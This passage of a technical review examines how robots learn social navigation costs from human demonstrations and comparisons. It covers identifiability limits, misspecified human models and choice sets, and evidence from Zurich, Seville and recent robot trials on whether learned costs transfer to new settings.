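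Starting at 8 m may be closer to human behaviour than it sounds. The robot could move sideways at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the gap between it and the person shrank by about 5 m while it changed lanes, leaving them roughly 3 m apart. A pedestrian can sidestep much faster and start later. People may therefore want a robot to make its passing side clear before they meet, as other pedestrians do, but a slow robot has to move differently from a person to do so. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) also found that a robot made hallway encounters easier to coordinate by signalling its passing side, which was more useful than showing its final destination.

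People also want more explicit signals from robots than they give each other. Fraune and Knepper, in *But Where Are You Going?!*, combined five small studies in Amazon warehouses, where people and robots move carts through the same aisles. Workers rarely used voice or hand signals with each other, because they could tell from the context where a colleague was going. But they wanted robots to have something like a car's indicators, and many wanted a sign that a robot had noticed them. A robot trained on recordings of these workers would learn to rarely signal, even though its intentions wouldn't be obvious to them.

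### When people want different things

Shiba and colleagues' participants disagreed about the early lane change, which the average ratings don't show. Some preferred the robot to keep moving smoothly, without visibly responding to them, and were willing to step aside themselves. "I kind of prefer no change, if we're just walking past," one said.

Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, found that people differ widely in how they trade time against risk for themselves. In an online study set during the COVID-19 pandemic, 82 people imagined fetching milk from a crowded supermarket. They could take 20 minutes and meet at most one sick person, take 5 minutes and meet two or three, or choose a route in between. The researchers varied the risks over nine trials and scored each choice from 0 for the slow, safe route to 1 for the fast, risky one.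 The overall average was 0.60, but individual averages ranged from 0 to 1. Participants also stated how much time and risk had mattered to them, and the answers for each ranged from 0% to 100%.

A standard questionnaire about willingness to take risks did not predict anyone's choice of route, so a robot can't learn much by asking people whether they are cautious in general. The students in Basu and colleagues' study were also poor judges of their own driving, but they strongly tended to prefer the ride they thought resembled it. Questions about a specific ride or encounter are probably more useful than questions about character.

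Suresh and colleagues also report that prospect theory described the choices better than expected risk. But prospect theory could not have done worse in their comparison, because they scored it on the closest of three patterns of choice and scored expected risk on only one. The participants were also choosing their own routes, and few were older than 30, so the study is better evidence that people differ than of how they want a robot to behave.

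A cost function fitted to the average across people can be wrong for those who differ most from that average. In an invented example, five people rate a robot according to Neggers and colleagues' curve with a = 5.7. Four have σ = 35 cm, and the fifth, who walks with a stick and can't step aside quickly, has σ = 70 cm.

| Passing distance | Each of the four | The fifth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
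| 80 cm | 6.3 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| 120 cm | 6.7 | 5.4 | 6.4 |

Moving the robot from 80 cm to 120 cm away would raise the average rating by about 0.65 points. If the operator counts the extra travel time as a loss of 0.8 points, the robot will stay at 80 cm, even though the fifth person would have gained 1.7 points. An operator could instead require that nobody's rating fall below 5, which would make the robot pass at a greater distance and slow down every delivery. The operator can use the data to compare ratings and travel times under each rule, but somebody still has to decide which rule is fair.

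Extra room at least does little harm to the other four people, but a compromise is worse when people want different kinds of behaviour. If some want the robot to change lanes early and others want it to hold a straight line, a compromise between the two would make it drift slightly to one side. This would not reassure the people who want a clear signal or please those who want the robot to carry on as it was. It would be better to choose one behaviour, or to learn which one each resident prefers, which is feasible in an apartment building where the robot meets the same people every day.

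Some minorities are missing from the data altogether. Shiba and colleagues studied employees in their twenties to fifties and, to protect people, excluded anyone who had had a traumatic experience with a robot. This removed some of the people most likely to want a robot to keep its distance. The researchers recommend that future studies include children, older people and people with disabilities.

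The warehouse workers proposed that robots give priority to whoever had the heaviest load, the most restricted view or the least mobility, which would protect some of these people. The workers already follow a similar rule among themselves, where someone with free hands steps aside for someone with a loaded cart. But when the researchers asked them to imagine more capable robots, workers also wanted people to have the right of way. The two wishes conflict when a robot with a full cart meets a worker with free hands, because the workers' existing rule would have the worker step aside.

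### What imitation is still good for

The best argument for making robots move like people is that people already know how to react to each other. Fraune and Knepper describe an implicit contract among warehouse workers, who move competently and expect others to do the same, so they can pass in aisles barely wider than their carts. A robot that follows local customs can join in without anyone having to learn how it works. NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* describes a survey about robots in lifts. Respondents often found human-like behaviour intuitive, but they sometimes preferred machine-like behaviour and did not always expect a robot to follow human conventions about who gets in first or where to stand.

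A robot can be predictable without moving like a person, as a tram is. Above all, the warehouse workers wanted consistent motion: straight lines, a constant distance from the walls and no sudden reversing. They even asked that robots not behave differently when a worker was in a hurry, although a considerate colleague would. Most of Kretzschmar and colleagues' computed runs looked human, but that doesn't show that they were predictable in this sense. However, the workers were describing what they thought they would like, and Fraune and Knepper warn that people may change their minds once they experience it.

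Imitation also works better when the demonstrator steers the robot. Someone with a joystick can hold the robot back instead of overtaking, keep it from driving behind a person at a noticeboard, or move it aside while a person is still 8 m ahead. Recordings of pedestrians would not reliably contain these behaviors. In de Heuvel and colleagues' study, the demonstrators were also the people the robot passed, so they could draw on how being passed felt.

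Usually, though, the people who meet a robot are not the ones who steered it in the demonstrations. In *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), people on two campuses met robots in head-on encounters, at intersections and in narrow doorways, and rated three methods: a classical planner, a method that copied demonstrations by people who had steered robots among pedestrians, and a hybrid. Participants generally preferred the hybrid to the other two. Demonstrations can therefore be useful even when copying them does not produce the robot people like most.

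*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* proposes learning from the moments when a driver overrides the automated car, which then adjusts its speed at that place. These corrections come from someone who is being driven, so they avoid the problem that Basu and colleagues found. A bystander has no controls to override a robot with, and the closest equivalent is stepping aside. In the experiment with the industrial robot, people moved further away when it started closer to them. But after accounting for the robot's distance, speed and direction, the researchers found no relationship between how far people moved and how comfortable they said they were.

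## When do the data leave the cost undetermined, or point to the wrong one?

A robot could learn the wrong cost even from unlimited recordings of people who moved exactly as they want robots to move. Several costs may fit the recordings equally well. The learning method may also make a false assumption, for instance about which paths a person could have taken, and more data may then only increase the confidence assigned to a wrong cost.

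### A corridor where everyone walks along the wall

A cost function is identifiable if enough data of the kind collected would single it out. Suppose all the demonstrations come from a corridor where oncoming people walk along one wall and someone steers a robot past them on the other side. If we ignore the person's width, the robot's distance from the person as it passes equals its distance from the wall the person is walking along. The cost is travel time in seconds, plus one weight times closeness to the person and another weight times closeness to that wall. Closeness is again how far the gap falls short of 1.2 m. The direct pass takes 10 seconds and leaves a gap of 0.4 m, while the wide pass takes 12 seconds and leaves a gap of 0.9 m.

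| Weights (person, wall) | Corridor, direct | Corridor, wide | Open hall, direct | Open hall, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| (3, 3) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| (0, 6) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 10.0 | 12.0 |

In the corridor, all three pairs of weights give every path the same cost, so no number of demonstrations there can show which pair is right. In an open hall with no wall nearby, only the first pair makes the robot pass well clear of the person. With (0, 6), the robot ignores the person, and only the planner's collision check keeps it from driving into them.

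The usual fitting procedure doesn't solve this. If maximum entropy IRL starts with both weights at zero, it always raises them by the same amount, because the two features are equal in every demonstration and every prediction. It therefore ends at (3, 3), which sends the robot down the direct pass in the hall, even though equal weights look like a sensible compromise. Kim and Pineau's penalty on the size of the weights doesn't help either, because the sizes add up to 6 in all three cases.

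### Changes that demonstrations cannot detect

Better corridors would fix the wall example, but some ambiguity remains whatever the features are. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which changes to a reward each kind of data fails to reveal, even with unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose.

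The simplest such change is multiplying all the weights by the same positive number. We can infer the overall size of the weights from demonstrations only if we know how noisy people's choices are, but a planner that minimises the cost doesn't need to use their overall size.

Potential shaping is harder to spot. It adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the cost of each step, where s is the situation before the step, s′ the situation after it, and Φ any function that gives each situation a number. The discount γ says how much a cost counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 1, everything in between cancels when the planner adds up a path, leaving Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, which is the same for every path between the same two points. For example, a learned cost might charge 3 for each move into a cell next to a person and refund 3 for each move out. An engineer who looked only at the charges would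 think the robot had learned to keep its distance, but they have no effect on which complete path it takes.

Potential shaping is also harmless in a new building, provided the robot plans all the way to the goal and uses the same discount. A local planner with a horizon of only a few metres compares paths that end in different places. It would count the penalty for ending up next to someone but not the later reduction that offsets it, so it could behave differently under two costs that cannot be told apart from any demonstration.

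The third change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, can seriously misrepresent what people mind. It shifts cost between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a robot drives into a narrow gap beside a person, who steps aside half the time. The true cost is 0 if the person steps aside and 10 if they stay and the robot squeezes past, so the average is 5. Costs of 5 and 5 have the same average, and so do costs of 10 and 0, which would mean that people mind stepping aside but don't mind the robot squeezing past. Someone steering the robot decides whether to enter the gap before knowing what the person will do, so their choices depend only on the average.

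In another building, people step aside nine times in ten. The average cost of entering the gap there is 1 under the true cost, 5 under the second and 9 under the third. More extreme costs also fit the training data. For example, a cost of −100 when the person steps aside and 110 when they don't averages 5 in the first building but −79 in the second, where the robot would seek out people to squeeze past. We can produce any average L in the second building by setting the first of these costs to (L − 1)/0.8 and the second to 10 minus the first.

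Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Suppose the outcomes of some actions have different probabilities in the new place than in training. For any true reward, and any number chosen for each of those actions, some reward fits the training data exactly as well as the true one and gives each action its chosen number as its expected value in the new place. The learned reward can therefore be wrong there by any amount, and the robot's behavior depends on which of the fitting rewards the algorithm happens to return.

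The theorem covers every data source that one could compute from a Q-function, which gives the expected long-run reward of each action in each situation. This includes demonstrations from people who always choose the best action or who choose noisily according to either of the standard models. It doesn't cover comparisons between recorded stretches of behaviour, because an onlooker can see whether the person stepped aside and judge that outcome separately. If the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, comparisons of stretches of any length determine the reward for everything that can happen in the training environment, but they give no information about events that are impossible there, such as a child running out of a classroom if all the recordings come from an office.

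The theorem also requires that the reward can depend on the outcome of an action. In many methods it depends only on the situation and the action, so redistribution alone cannot change it. But Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that redistribution and shaping together can still change such a reward by the average of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This average depends on how people move in the training environment, so the change may not cancel out in other environments. A weighted sum of a few features leaves much less room for such changes, which is a good reason to use one, but even two weights can be ambiguous, as in the wall example.

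### People who don't choose as the method assumes

All these results assume that the method uses the right model of how people choose. Suppose a walker can step aside now, at a cost of 1 in effort, or squeeze past someone four seconds later. If the walker discounts future costs by 20% per second, the squeeze counts for only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of its full cost. If the walker doesn't step aside, the full cost of the squeeze could therefore be as high as 2.4, but a method that assumes no discounting would estimate it at less than 1.

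Skalse and Abate asked how far a real person can depart from the assumed model before the method learns a wrong reward, even with unlimited data. Their looser standard requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stricter one requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
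|---|---|---|
| The person always chooses the best action | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann: better actions are more likely | If the person's most frequent action is always the best one | If only the amount of randomness is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If only the amount of randomness is wrong |

Maximum causal entropy extends maximum entropy IRL to movements with uncertain outcomes. The Boltzmann model, the action-based one that Bayesian IRL often uses, allows the most kinds of mistakes, since it only requires that the best action remain people's most common one. But habits can break this condition. If most people in a hospital corridor cut through a waiting group because everyone else does, the method will learn that cutting through is best.

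None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount or a wrong assumption about how actions lead to outcomes. This is a problem for social navigation, because engineers often choose the discount for convenience, and the outcome of a robot's movement depends on how people react. But Skalse and Abate count any difference in the best policies, however small, as a failure. They presume, but didn't prove, that a nearly correct discount gives nearly correct policies.

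Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how small errors in the model of the person affect the inferred weights. They measured the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. Their first result is that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a large error in the weights. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a hypothetical person who differs from the model as little as you like in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the likeliest ones. The squared distance between this person's true weights and the inferred ones is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of weights.

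This person is quite artificial, though. The proof changes the model's probabilities only in tiny regions around the actions that happen to be in the dataset, and a real person's habits wouldn't line up with a recording in this way. Hong and colleagues' second result rules such people out and gives a bound:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence

Halving the error in the model then halves the bound. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the weights change, and it must be positive for both the model and the real person. Roughly, this means that if raising a weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The result also assumes that the data identify the weights. In the wall example they don't, and c is zero, because moving weight from the person to the wall leaves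 every probability unchanged.

Hong and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and in a computer game where the player lands a spacecraft. In one test, they trained a policy to imitate ten people playing the game. The error in the inferred reward fell as they moved the assumed model of the player from near-perfect towards this policy. This is encouraging, but the only unknown was a single number, the position of the landing pad. Inferring how people trade time against closeness to others is harder. The bound also applies only to the weights, and Hong and colleagues point out that a small error in the weights can cause a large loss in a new environment.

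Larger errors can leave a robot worse off than if it had ignored the demonstrations. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with eight kinds of departure from perfect choice, such as short-sightedness, optimism and overestimating their control over events. When the simulated people had a systematic bias but the method treated them as only noisy, the inferred reward could be worse than the robot's initial guess. Knowing the kind of bias was often enough to improve the inference greatly, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

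A demonstrator's bias can even help a robot learn their reward if the method accounts for it. Chan and colleagues simulated a merging task with four possible rewards, which gave the robot two bits of uncertainty. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards and revealed less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and revealed about one bit. Similarly, a pedestrian who plans far ahead might avoid everyone so smoothly that their path reveals little about how much they mind being close to people. But Chan and colleagues simulated all their drivers, and a robot watching a stranger can't be assumed to have information about how far ahead they plan.

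### Options the person never had

In the earlier example with four passes, adding an unused pass to the list changed the learned trade-off from 3 seconds to 2.7. The error can be much larger when the list contains a good option that the person couldn't take. Suppose a trolley blocks the wide pass in the corridor, so a person can either take the direct pass or wait until the way is clear. Waiting brings their total time to 20 seconds. With a time weight of 1, they will take the direct pass if their closeness weight is below 12.5. A robot that doesn't detect the trolley will treat the wide pass as an option they turned down, and infer that their closeness weight is below 4.

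Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, classified errors in the robot's list of the person's options by whether the best option was really available to the person, and by how the list differed from the person's real options. They simulated 24 cases of each kind in four grid worlds, where a path's reward depended on its length and on how much lava it crossed. The loss is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options, so a negative loss means the error helped.

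| Best option | Robot's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Available to the person | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Available to the person | Has all of the person's options and extra ones | −0.04 |
| Available to the person | Leaves out some and has extra ones | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Has all of the person's options and extra ones | 0.228 |
| Only on the robot's list | Leaves out some and has extra ones | 2.059 |

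The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so the robot often behaved just as well with the wrong list. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of them 24.7. These happen when the person picks the best of several bad options and the robot's list contains only that option and better ones. Suppose someone can pass another person only at 0.2 m or 0.4 m, and chooses 0.4 m. If the robot's list is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 m, all equally quick, it infers that the person likes to be close to others.

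Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list because this makes the error in the last row less likely. If the list had included 0.2 m, the robot would at least have seen that the person turned down something closer. But a long list is more likely to contain good options that the person didn't have, as in the trolley example. In another of their tests, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also included a path that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. This extra path led to a loss of 0.666. It would be safer to record what blocked people's way or view, so that the list is correct from the start.

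### A push with no matching feature

People may also care about something that the cost function leaves out. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a cup too close to someone's body. The person pushes the arm away, but its cost function has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to change the arm's height above the table, which is a feature, so the arm learns to move closer to the table.

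Their remedy is to check whether the push makes sense as an attempt to change the features that the robot knows about. The software calculates the smallest push, u*, that would have changed those features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, u:

β = k / (2(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and β is the robot's confidence that it understands the push. Suppose a downward push of size 3 would have been enough to bring the cup as close to the table as the person's push did. If the person's push had size 3.2, the difference in the brackets is about 1.2. If it was mostly sideways and had size 10, the difference is 91, and the confidence is over 70 times lower. The robot then changes the weights in proportion to the probability that one of its features explains the push.

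Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who corrected the height of a cup or the angle at which the arm held it. When the arm lacked the relevant feature, its final behaviour was significantly closer to the target with the confidence check than without it. When it had the feature, the check made no difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the check, but they didn't rate the arm significantly higher for doing the task as they wanted or for understanding them. This makes sense, because the check prevents the arm from learning something wrong but doesn't teach it what the person meant.

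The check can also fail when a path meant to satisfy one preference happens to fit another. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When they were asked to protect the laptop, for which the arm had a feature, the arm inferred the preference correctly and with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which it had no feature, its confidence was low, as it should be. But when people started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop. From one such path, the arm inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

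This repeats the wall example, with the person missing from the list of features. Other participants' paths avoided their own bodies but not the laptop. When all 12 demonstrations were combined, the arm's confidence was lower, but its estimate still favored the laptop. A more flexible cost function makes this problem harder to detect. A neural network can fit almost any single push, so the robot may need many varied corrections before it becomes clear that no cost function it can learn fits them all.

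### More places and more kinds of data

Recording people in several places is the most direct way to reduce ambiguity. A single demonstration in an open hall could separate (6, 0) from (0, 6) if the person steering had a reason to go round someone. In the narrow gap example, suppose the data show that the average cost is 5 in the first building and 1 in the second, where people step aside nine times in ten. If each outcome has the same cost in both buildings, only costs of 0 and 10 fit both averages. With three possible outcomes, the robot would need data from a third building with different probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions a proof by Cao and colleagues that several environments can reduce ambiguity in this way for rewards that depend on the situation and the action.

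The places have to differ in the right respect, since a hundred corridors where everyone walks along the wall are no better than one. More places also don't correct a wrong model of how people choose, because people who plan only a short way ahead do so everywhere. The extra places may still reveal that something is wrong if no single cost fits all the recordings.

Combining different kinds of data can also help. Skalse and colleagues proved that using two data sources leaves less ambiguity than using either alone if each rules out some rewards that the other can't. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment. Comparisons are useful alongside demonstrations because they can separate outcomes that demonstrations average together, and because simulated comparisons can show people scenes that never occurred in the recordings. But if people want a robot to behave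 differently than they do, demonstrations and comparisons reflect different costs, and a method that fits both at once may recover neither.

Learning the model of choice from data as well is difficult in practice, according to work by Shah and colleagues cited in Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper. The paper also cites impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann for learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour. For example, a pedestrian who always keeps away from others may dislike closeness and choose well, or like closeness and choose as badly as possible. The recording fits both explanations, and we reject the second only because of what we already know about people.

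### Planning for every cost that fits

If the data can't determine the cost, the robot can keep all the candidates and choose a path that is acceptable under each of them. Bayesian IRL similarly keeps the candidates but gives each a probability. This works when one of the candidates is right, but if none is, the robot can become almost certain of a bad one. Suppose there are only two candidates, and one gives each of a person's choices a probability of 20% while the other gives each 10%. A robot that starts out undecided will be 99.9% sure of the first after ten choices, even though that candidate explains the choices poorly. Bobu and colleagues' confidence check addresses this by measuring how well the best candidate fits the data, as well as whether it fits better than the others.

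Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a rule that needs no probabilities. The robot computes each option's loss under every reward that fits the data, then chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss. In path planning, a path's loss under a given reward is how much worse it is than the best path under that reward.

In the open hall, the direct pass is worst under weights of (6, 0), where its cost is 1.0 higher than that of the wide pass. The wide pass is worst under (0, 6), where its cost is 2.0 higher. If the robot has to choose between them, the rule therefore selects the direct pass. The rule protects the robot against the largest possible mistake, but it treats the robot's two wasted seconds as a mistake in the same way as a person's discomfort. An engineer who wants the robot to be careful around people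 when it is unsure has to include that preference in the loss.

The rule also shows how much the data leave undetermined. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a simulated person called Alice likes some objects on a road more than others, and the algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers driving on the right to driving on the left. The true value was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that fit it gave values from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas a reward picked arbitrarily from those that fit could be wrong by 1.64. The range includes negative numbers, so the feedback hadn't established which side Alice preferred, and a single learned reward would not have shown this.

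Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm mainly handles questions of this kind, about how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, and they tested it only on this small example. The engineer can allow for imperfect demonstrators by specifying how far from the best their behaviour might be. But the guarantee holds only if the true reward is among the candidates. For the pharmacy robot, every candidate built from travel time and closeness leaves out who arrived first, so even the worst case among them doesn't include the anger of the people the robot pushes in front of.

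## Do learned costs hold up in new places and situations?

A learned cost is supposed to stay useful when the surroundings change, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds that a learned reward may also work on other robots. The theory of ambiguity shows that a cost can fail badly when transferred to a new setting or robot, but not how often. How often it fails depends partly on what changes. A new scene in a familiar kind of place only rearranges the people and furniture. A new site can also have different local habits, and a bigger crowd can produce situations that never came up in training. A different robot has its own size, speed and sensors, and people may react to it differently.

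### New scenes of the same kind

Most of the evidence comes from new scenes in the same place, because researchers usually test on recordings held back from the place where they trained. Kathuria and colleagues, for example, learned a cost function from 15 demonstrations in a simulated narrow crossing and tested it on unseen cases in the same crossing.

A small change in the situation can make a robot fail even when its learned cost isn't at fault. In *A Framework for Modelling Local Human-Robot Interactions based on unsupervised learning*, Ramón-Vigo, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues had an expert steer a telepresence robot towards a standing person in an empty room. They recorded the distances and angles between robot and person, and built a cost that was high for combinations the expert rarely produced. Then they put an obstacle in the robot's way in simulation. The planner found no path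 within 100 seconds when it sampled positions only where the demonstrations made them likely, but it reached the goal when it drew 5% of its samples from the whole floor. The cost was the same both times, so the failure came from sampling too narrowly.

### From one Zurich street to another

*Transferring human navigation behaviors into a robot local planner*, by Ramón-Vigo, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, reports the most direct test of a learned cost at a new site. They used overhead recordings of pedestrians at two places in Zurich, a busy pavement by a hotel entrance and the main building of ETH university. One place supplied 103 short stretches of walking by 51 people, and the other supplied 47 by 28 people. From these, they used Gaussian-process IRL to learn a cost that depends on the distance, direction and heading of the nearest person.

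To test a cost, the researchers followed pedestrians they had not used for learning. At each moment they compared the pedestrian's actual speed and turning rate with those that were best under the learned cost. They did the same with a hand-written proxemic cost, an egg-shaped hill with a spread of 1.2 m in front of the person and 0.6 m behind. Pérez-Higueras later repeated the experiment with a version that also measured how crowded three regions in front of the walker were. The average errors in speed, in metres per second, were:

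| Tested at | Learned at | Learned cost | Learned cost with density | Proxemic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Hotel | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Hotel | University | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| University | University | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| University | Hotel | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The original cost did about as well at the other site as the cost learned there. The same paper reports a second set of errors, which differ somewhat but support the same conclusion. Learning from both sites together did not clearly improve the results. The learned cost also reproduced pedestrians' speeds better than the proxemic cost did in every combination.

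However, the proxemic cost was not learned from data, so its error at the hotel should be the same in both rows, but it is 0.36 in one and 0.28 in the other. This is probably because the rows used different test pedestrians, since each test left out the people who had supplied the training data. Comparing the costs within a row is therefore fairer. At the hotel, the error of the version with density was 0.15 lower than that of the proxemic cost when it was trained there, but only 0.01 lower when it was trained at the university. At the university, the difference shrank only from 0.14 to 0.12. The experiment shows no collapse at a new site, but it is too noisy to rule out a considerable loss.

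Moving between these two sites was also an easy test. Ramón-Vigo and colleagues note that the sites are quite similar and ask for tests in more varied walking conditions. At both sites, the nearest person was usually walking in the same direction as the pedestrian, less often coming the other way, and hardly ever crossing. A station hall where streams of people cross would have been a harder test. The method of comparison also made the test easier, because the researchers never carried out the computed actions. Each prediction started from the pedestrian's true position, so small errors could not build up into a bad path.

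The test compared learned costs with recordings of pedestrians in Zurich. In these recordings, the nearest person was sometimes only half a metre away, usually to the side, as when two people walk together. A cost that kept a robot further away would have scored worse, even if people preferred the extra distance.

### One person or everyone nearby

The Zurich cost depends only on the nearest person, but a robot in a crowd must handle several at once. Ramón-Vigo and colleagues tried the simplest extension, which applies the one-person result to everyone within the local planning area and chooses the action with the best total. Across the four combinations in the table and two that mixed the training data, the average speed error rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31 m/s. The error hardly changed in three of the six cases and rose in the other three.

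A sum can be wrong because people's effects on a walker don't simply add up. If a couple passes on the walker's left, the partner on the far side gives the walker little extra reason to move over, but the sum counts both. Ramón-Vigo and colleagues conclude that crowds need other features. Pérez-Higueras's results give this some support, since summing lowered the error slightly, from 0.24 to 0.22, in the version that included density.

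Density features can cause a problem when the new crowd is larger. Suppose a cost has separate weights for empty, half-full and packed cells, and all the demonstrations come from a quiet building. If neither the demonstrator nor the predicted paths enter a packed cell, maximum entropy IRL does not change the weight for packed cells. If that weight started at zero, it stays at zero, while the weight for half-full cells may have become clearly positive. In a busy station, the robot would then prefer packed cells to half-full ones.

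Some methods also become impractical as crowds grow. Baghi and Dudek write that Kretzschmar and colleagues' joint approach does not scale to a few dozen people. Chandra and colleagues argue that dense crowds need a separate cost for each person, but we can't infer from this how a cost learned in a sparse crowd would perform in a dense one.

Researchers have run tests of that kind on policies. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) describes a policy that drove, without retraining, through simulated streets with 4 or fewer, 5 to 9, or 10 to 14 pedestrians. It collided less often than a competing policy and reached its goal much more often. It also spent 10.6 seconds per run in people's personal space and another 2.1 seconds in their intimate space, so a policy can reach its goal in a new crowd and still come very close to people.

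### From Zurich to a palace in Seville

Pérez-Higueras also transferred the Zurich cost from pedestrians to real robots in Spain. The robots' dynamic window planner already weighed the distance to the goal, to obstacles and to the planned route, and he added the learned cost as a fourth term. He set all four weights by hand, so the Zurich data determined which positions near a person were better or worse, but not how much this mattered compared with reaching the goal.

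The first tests took place outdoors at a university in Seville, with a small wheeled robot and four runs per method. In one setup, three people stood talking. In the other, five people walked towards the robot, across its path or past it.

| Social cost in the planner | Standing: time | Standing: closest | Walking: time | Walking: closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 s | 0.82 m | 59 s | 0.20 m |
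| Proxemic | 71 s | 1.05 m | 68 s | 0.38 m |
| Learned, nearest person | 54 s | 1.29 m | 69 s | 0.20 m |
| Learned, summed over everyone | 59 s | 1.69 m | 61 s | 0.60 m |
| Learned, density only | 51 s | 0.87 m | 65 s | 0.47 m |
| Learned, nearest person and density | 53 s | 1.01 m | 60 s | 0.33 m |

With the nearest-person cost, the robot stayed half a metre farther from standing people than with no social cost, and took about four seconds longer. Among walking people, it took ten seconds longer than with no social cost and came just as close to them. This is surprising for a cost learned from walkers, but four runs are too few to draw a firm conclusion. The summed version kept the largest minimum distance in both arrangements, even though it had been slightly worse at predicting Zurich pedestrians. Pérez-Higueras suspects that inefficient programming caused some of the proxemic version's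 delay, so its times may be longer than the method requires.

He considered the combination of nearest person and density most suitable for crowds. In the summer of 2014, an 80 kg guide robot with the learned social cost gave tours of the Royal Alcázar, a palace with about 1.5 million visitors a year. It completed 81% of its 26 missions. Tablecloths flapping in the wind blocked the robot in one failure, and faulty hardware caused most of the others. Visitors who followed the robot said they felt safe, but found it jerky and often couldn't tell where it was going.

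This is still one of the longest trials of a learned social cost outside a laboratory. But the researchers ran no tours with the cost switched off, so nobody knows how much the cost contributed. The robot's top speed was 0.8 m/s, near the bottom of the 0.7 to 2.1 m/s range in the Zurich data. People following a guide also don't want the same things as people who happen to share a pavement.

### Recent tests on other robots

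Very few tests in 2025 and 2026 have moved the learned cost itself to a new setting. The clearest test is of HALO, a reward that Seneviratne and colleagues learned from yes-or-no answers about camera images from wheeled and legged robots, mostly on a campus in Texas. They then used the reward at three new locations on a wheeled Clearpath Husky, a robot that had supplied none of the data.

In ten runs at each of the three locations, a dynamic window planner with the reward as an additional cost reached its goal 70%, 70% and 40% of the time. The ordinary planner reached it 80%, 100% and 0% of the time. The third location had glass walls, which the ordinary planner's laser scanner didn't detect. The planner with the reward used a camera instead, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the sensor. The results do show that adding the reward didn't guarantee a more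 reliable robot.

The results also depended on which reinforcement learning algorithm optimised the reward. At the first location, two policies trained on the same reward with different algorithms reached the goal in 80% and 10% of runs. A poor result on a new robot could therefore come from the planner or the training rather than the cost.

With HALO, the Husky didn't seem to account for its own width, which Seneviratne and colleagues attributed to training data from robots with different widths and turning circles. The reward depends on the image and the proposed movement but has no input for the robot's size. If a narrow robot drove safely through a gap, the reward can give the same movement a high score for a robot that doesn't fit. The Husky also sometimes avoided an obstacle, then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of view. Some versions of the reward saved during training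 worked better outdoors and others worked better around people indoors, which the researchers could find out only by testing them.

Liao and colleagues transferred a smaller part of a cost, the three weights that balance the terms of their costmap. They chose these weights by trying out values on a single recorded drive, then kept them for their corridor test, where the robot needed no interventions. This result is encouraging for the weights, but most of the social judgement didn't have to transfer because a vision-language model scored individual people and objects afresh in each scene.

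Other recent studies transfer a trained policy rather than the learned cost. Policies trained on CHOP's preference comparisons drove a four-legged robot in the real world, as part of 135 trials that also included policies without this training. Chen and colleagues learned SPLC's reward in a simulation with six pedestrians, used it to train a policy there, and then ran the policy on a small real robot among five people in a short demonstration. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) instead retrains its policy for each robot, using about two hours of new data and comparisons drawn from moments when a person intervened. These results don't show whether the learned reward would still rank paths sensibly in the new place. Gonon and Billard's older test comes closer, because they moved the cost itself from a shopping mall to a campus.

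### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

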